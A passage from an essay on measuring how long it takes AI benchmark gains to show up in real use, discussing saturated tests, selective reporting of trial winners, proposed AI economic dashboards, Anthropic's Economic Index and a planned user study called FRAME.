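Saturated tests, on which the best models score close to 100%, make the lag hard to measure because they can't show when a stronger capability arrives. They also distort trials that compare causes. If the old model already settles 98% of test claims correctly, a better one can add at most two percentage points, so framing may look more important only because the test is too easy for both models. Researchers need harder tasks before models saturate the old ones, and should run both sets for a while to connect the scores. Open-world evaluations can also reveal problems that don't show up in scores.

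Companies rarely announce that their AI project failed. If 100 insurers try a feedback loop and the five best publish, readers will overestimate what a loop can do. The same thing happens inside one company when it tests many versions and reports the winner. Tian and colleagues give a limit on the resulting exaggeration. If *K* versions each have a random error with a standard deviation of *s*, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the winner's measured score exceeds its true score on average by at most:

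*s* × √(2 ln *K*)

When the best of 20 versions is chosen and each score has an error of two percentage points, the winning score overstates performance by at most about 4.9 points on average. Measuring the winner again on new claims corrects this. To address the wider problem of unreported failures, companies would have to register trials publicly before starting them and report every result, as drug companies must for many clinical trials. An unreported failure would then at least show up as a registered trial without results.

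### Which projects could supply the data?

In *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson predicted that 2026 would bring "AI economic dashboards" with monthly figures. They would use payroll, platform and usage data to track, by task and occupation, where AI raises productivity, displaces workers or creates new roles.

Such dashboards would be very useful for testing the claim about speed, because anyone could compare the monthly figures with an old forecast. They could also help measure the lag by showing when use reached a given level. But they would provide little evidence about causes. A payroll record may show that an insurer hired fewer trainees, but it doesn't record which model the insurer used or whether anyone had redesigned the work.

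Anthropic's Economic Index, which studies how people use Claude, is better suited to measuring the lag between test results and actual use. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude read anonymised transcripts and estimate how complex each task was and whether Claude had succeeded. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the estimated success rate for requests sent through other software falls to 50% when tasks would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chats, where users can correct Claude along the way, it falls to 50% at about 19 hours. If Anthropic published these figures every month, researchers could compare them with the length of tasks that models can complete in tests.

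In the index, people also leave more decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in ordinary chats. The difference is 0.37 points overall on a five-point scale and still 0.26 when both products run the same model, Sonnet, so the product itself seems to affect how much people delegate. But users chose the product themselves, and leaving more decisions to Claude doesn't mean they got better results.

The index can't show whether effects reach companies or the public. Claude judges its own success from the transcript, so if it writes a letter telling a customer about a decision, the index can't show whether the customer later appealed. The data also leave out use of other companies' models. Anthropic changed its sampling and classification methods for the June edition, so researchers would need figures from both the old and new methods for the same months before they could trust a trend across the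 change.

FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University, proposes to directly observe people using AI. In Schwartz and Waters' plan, thousands of people would work through realistic tasks online and report when they ignored, corrected or abandoned the AI, while scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same tasks. If the scripted sessions produced a usable claims letter 90% of the time and people managed it 60% of the time, the 30-point gap would roughly measure how much capability is lost in use. A gap that narrowed with each new model would suggest that people were getting more of the available value, but it wouldn't measure the lag in months.

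FRAME could also help test the claim about causes by randomly assigning participants to different models and harnesses. It would capture people who give up, whom feedback buttons and incident reports tend to miss. But its participants would do substitute tasks outside their own workplaces, without delays such as waiting four days for a manager to approve a payment. The trials therefore couldn't show how long an insurer would need to change the rule requiring that approval.
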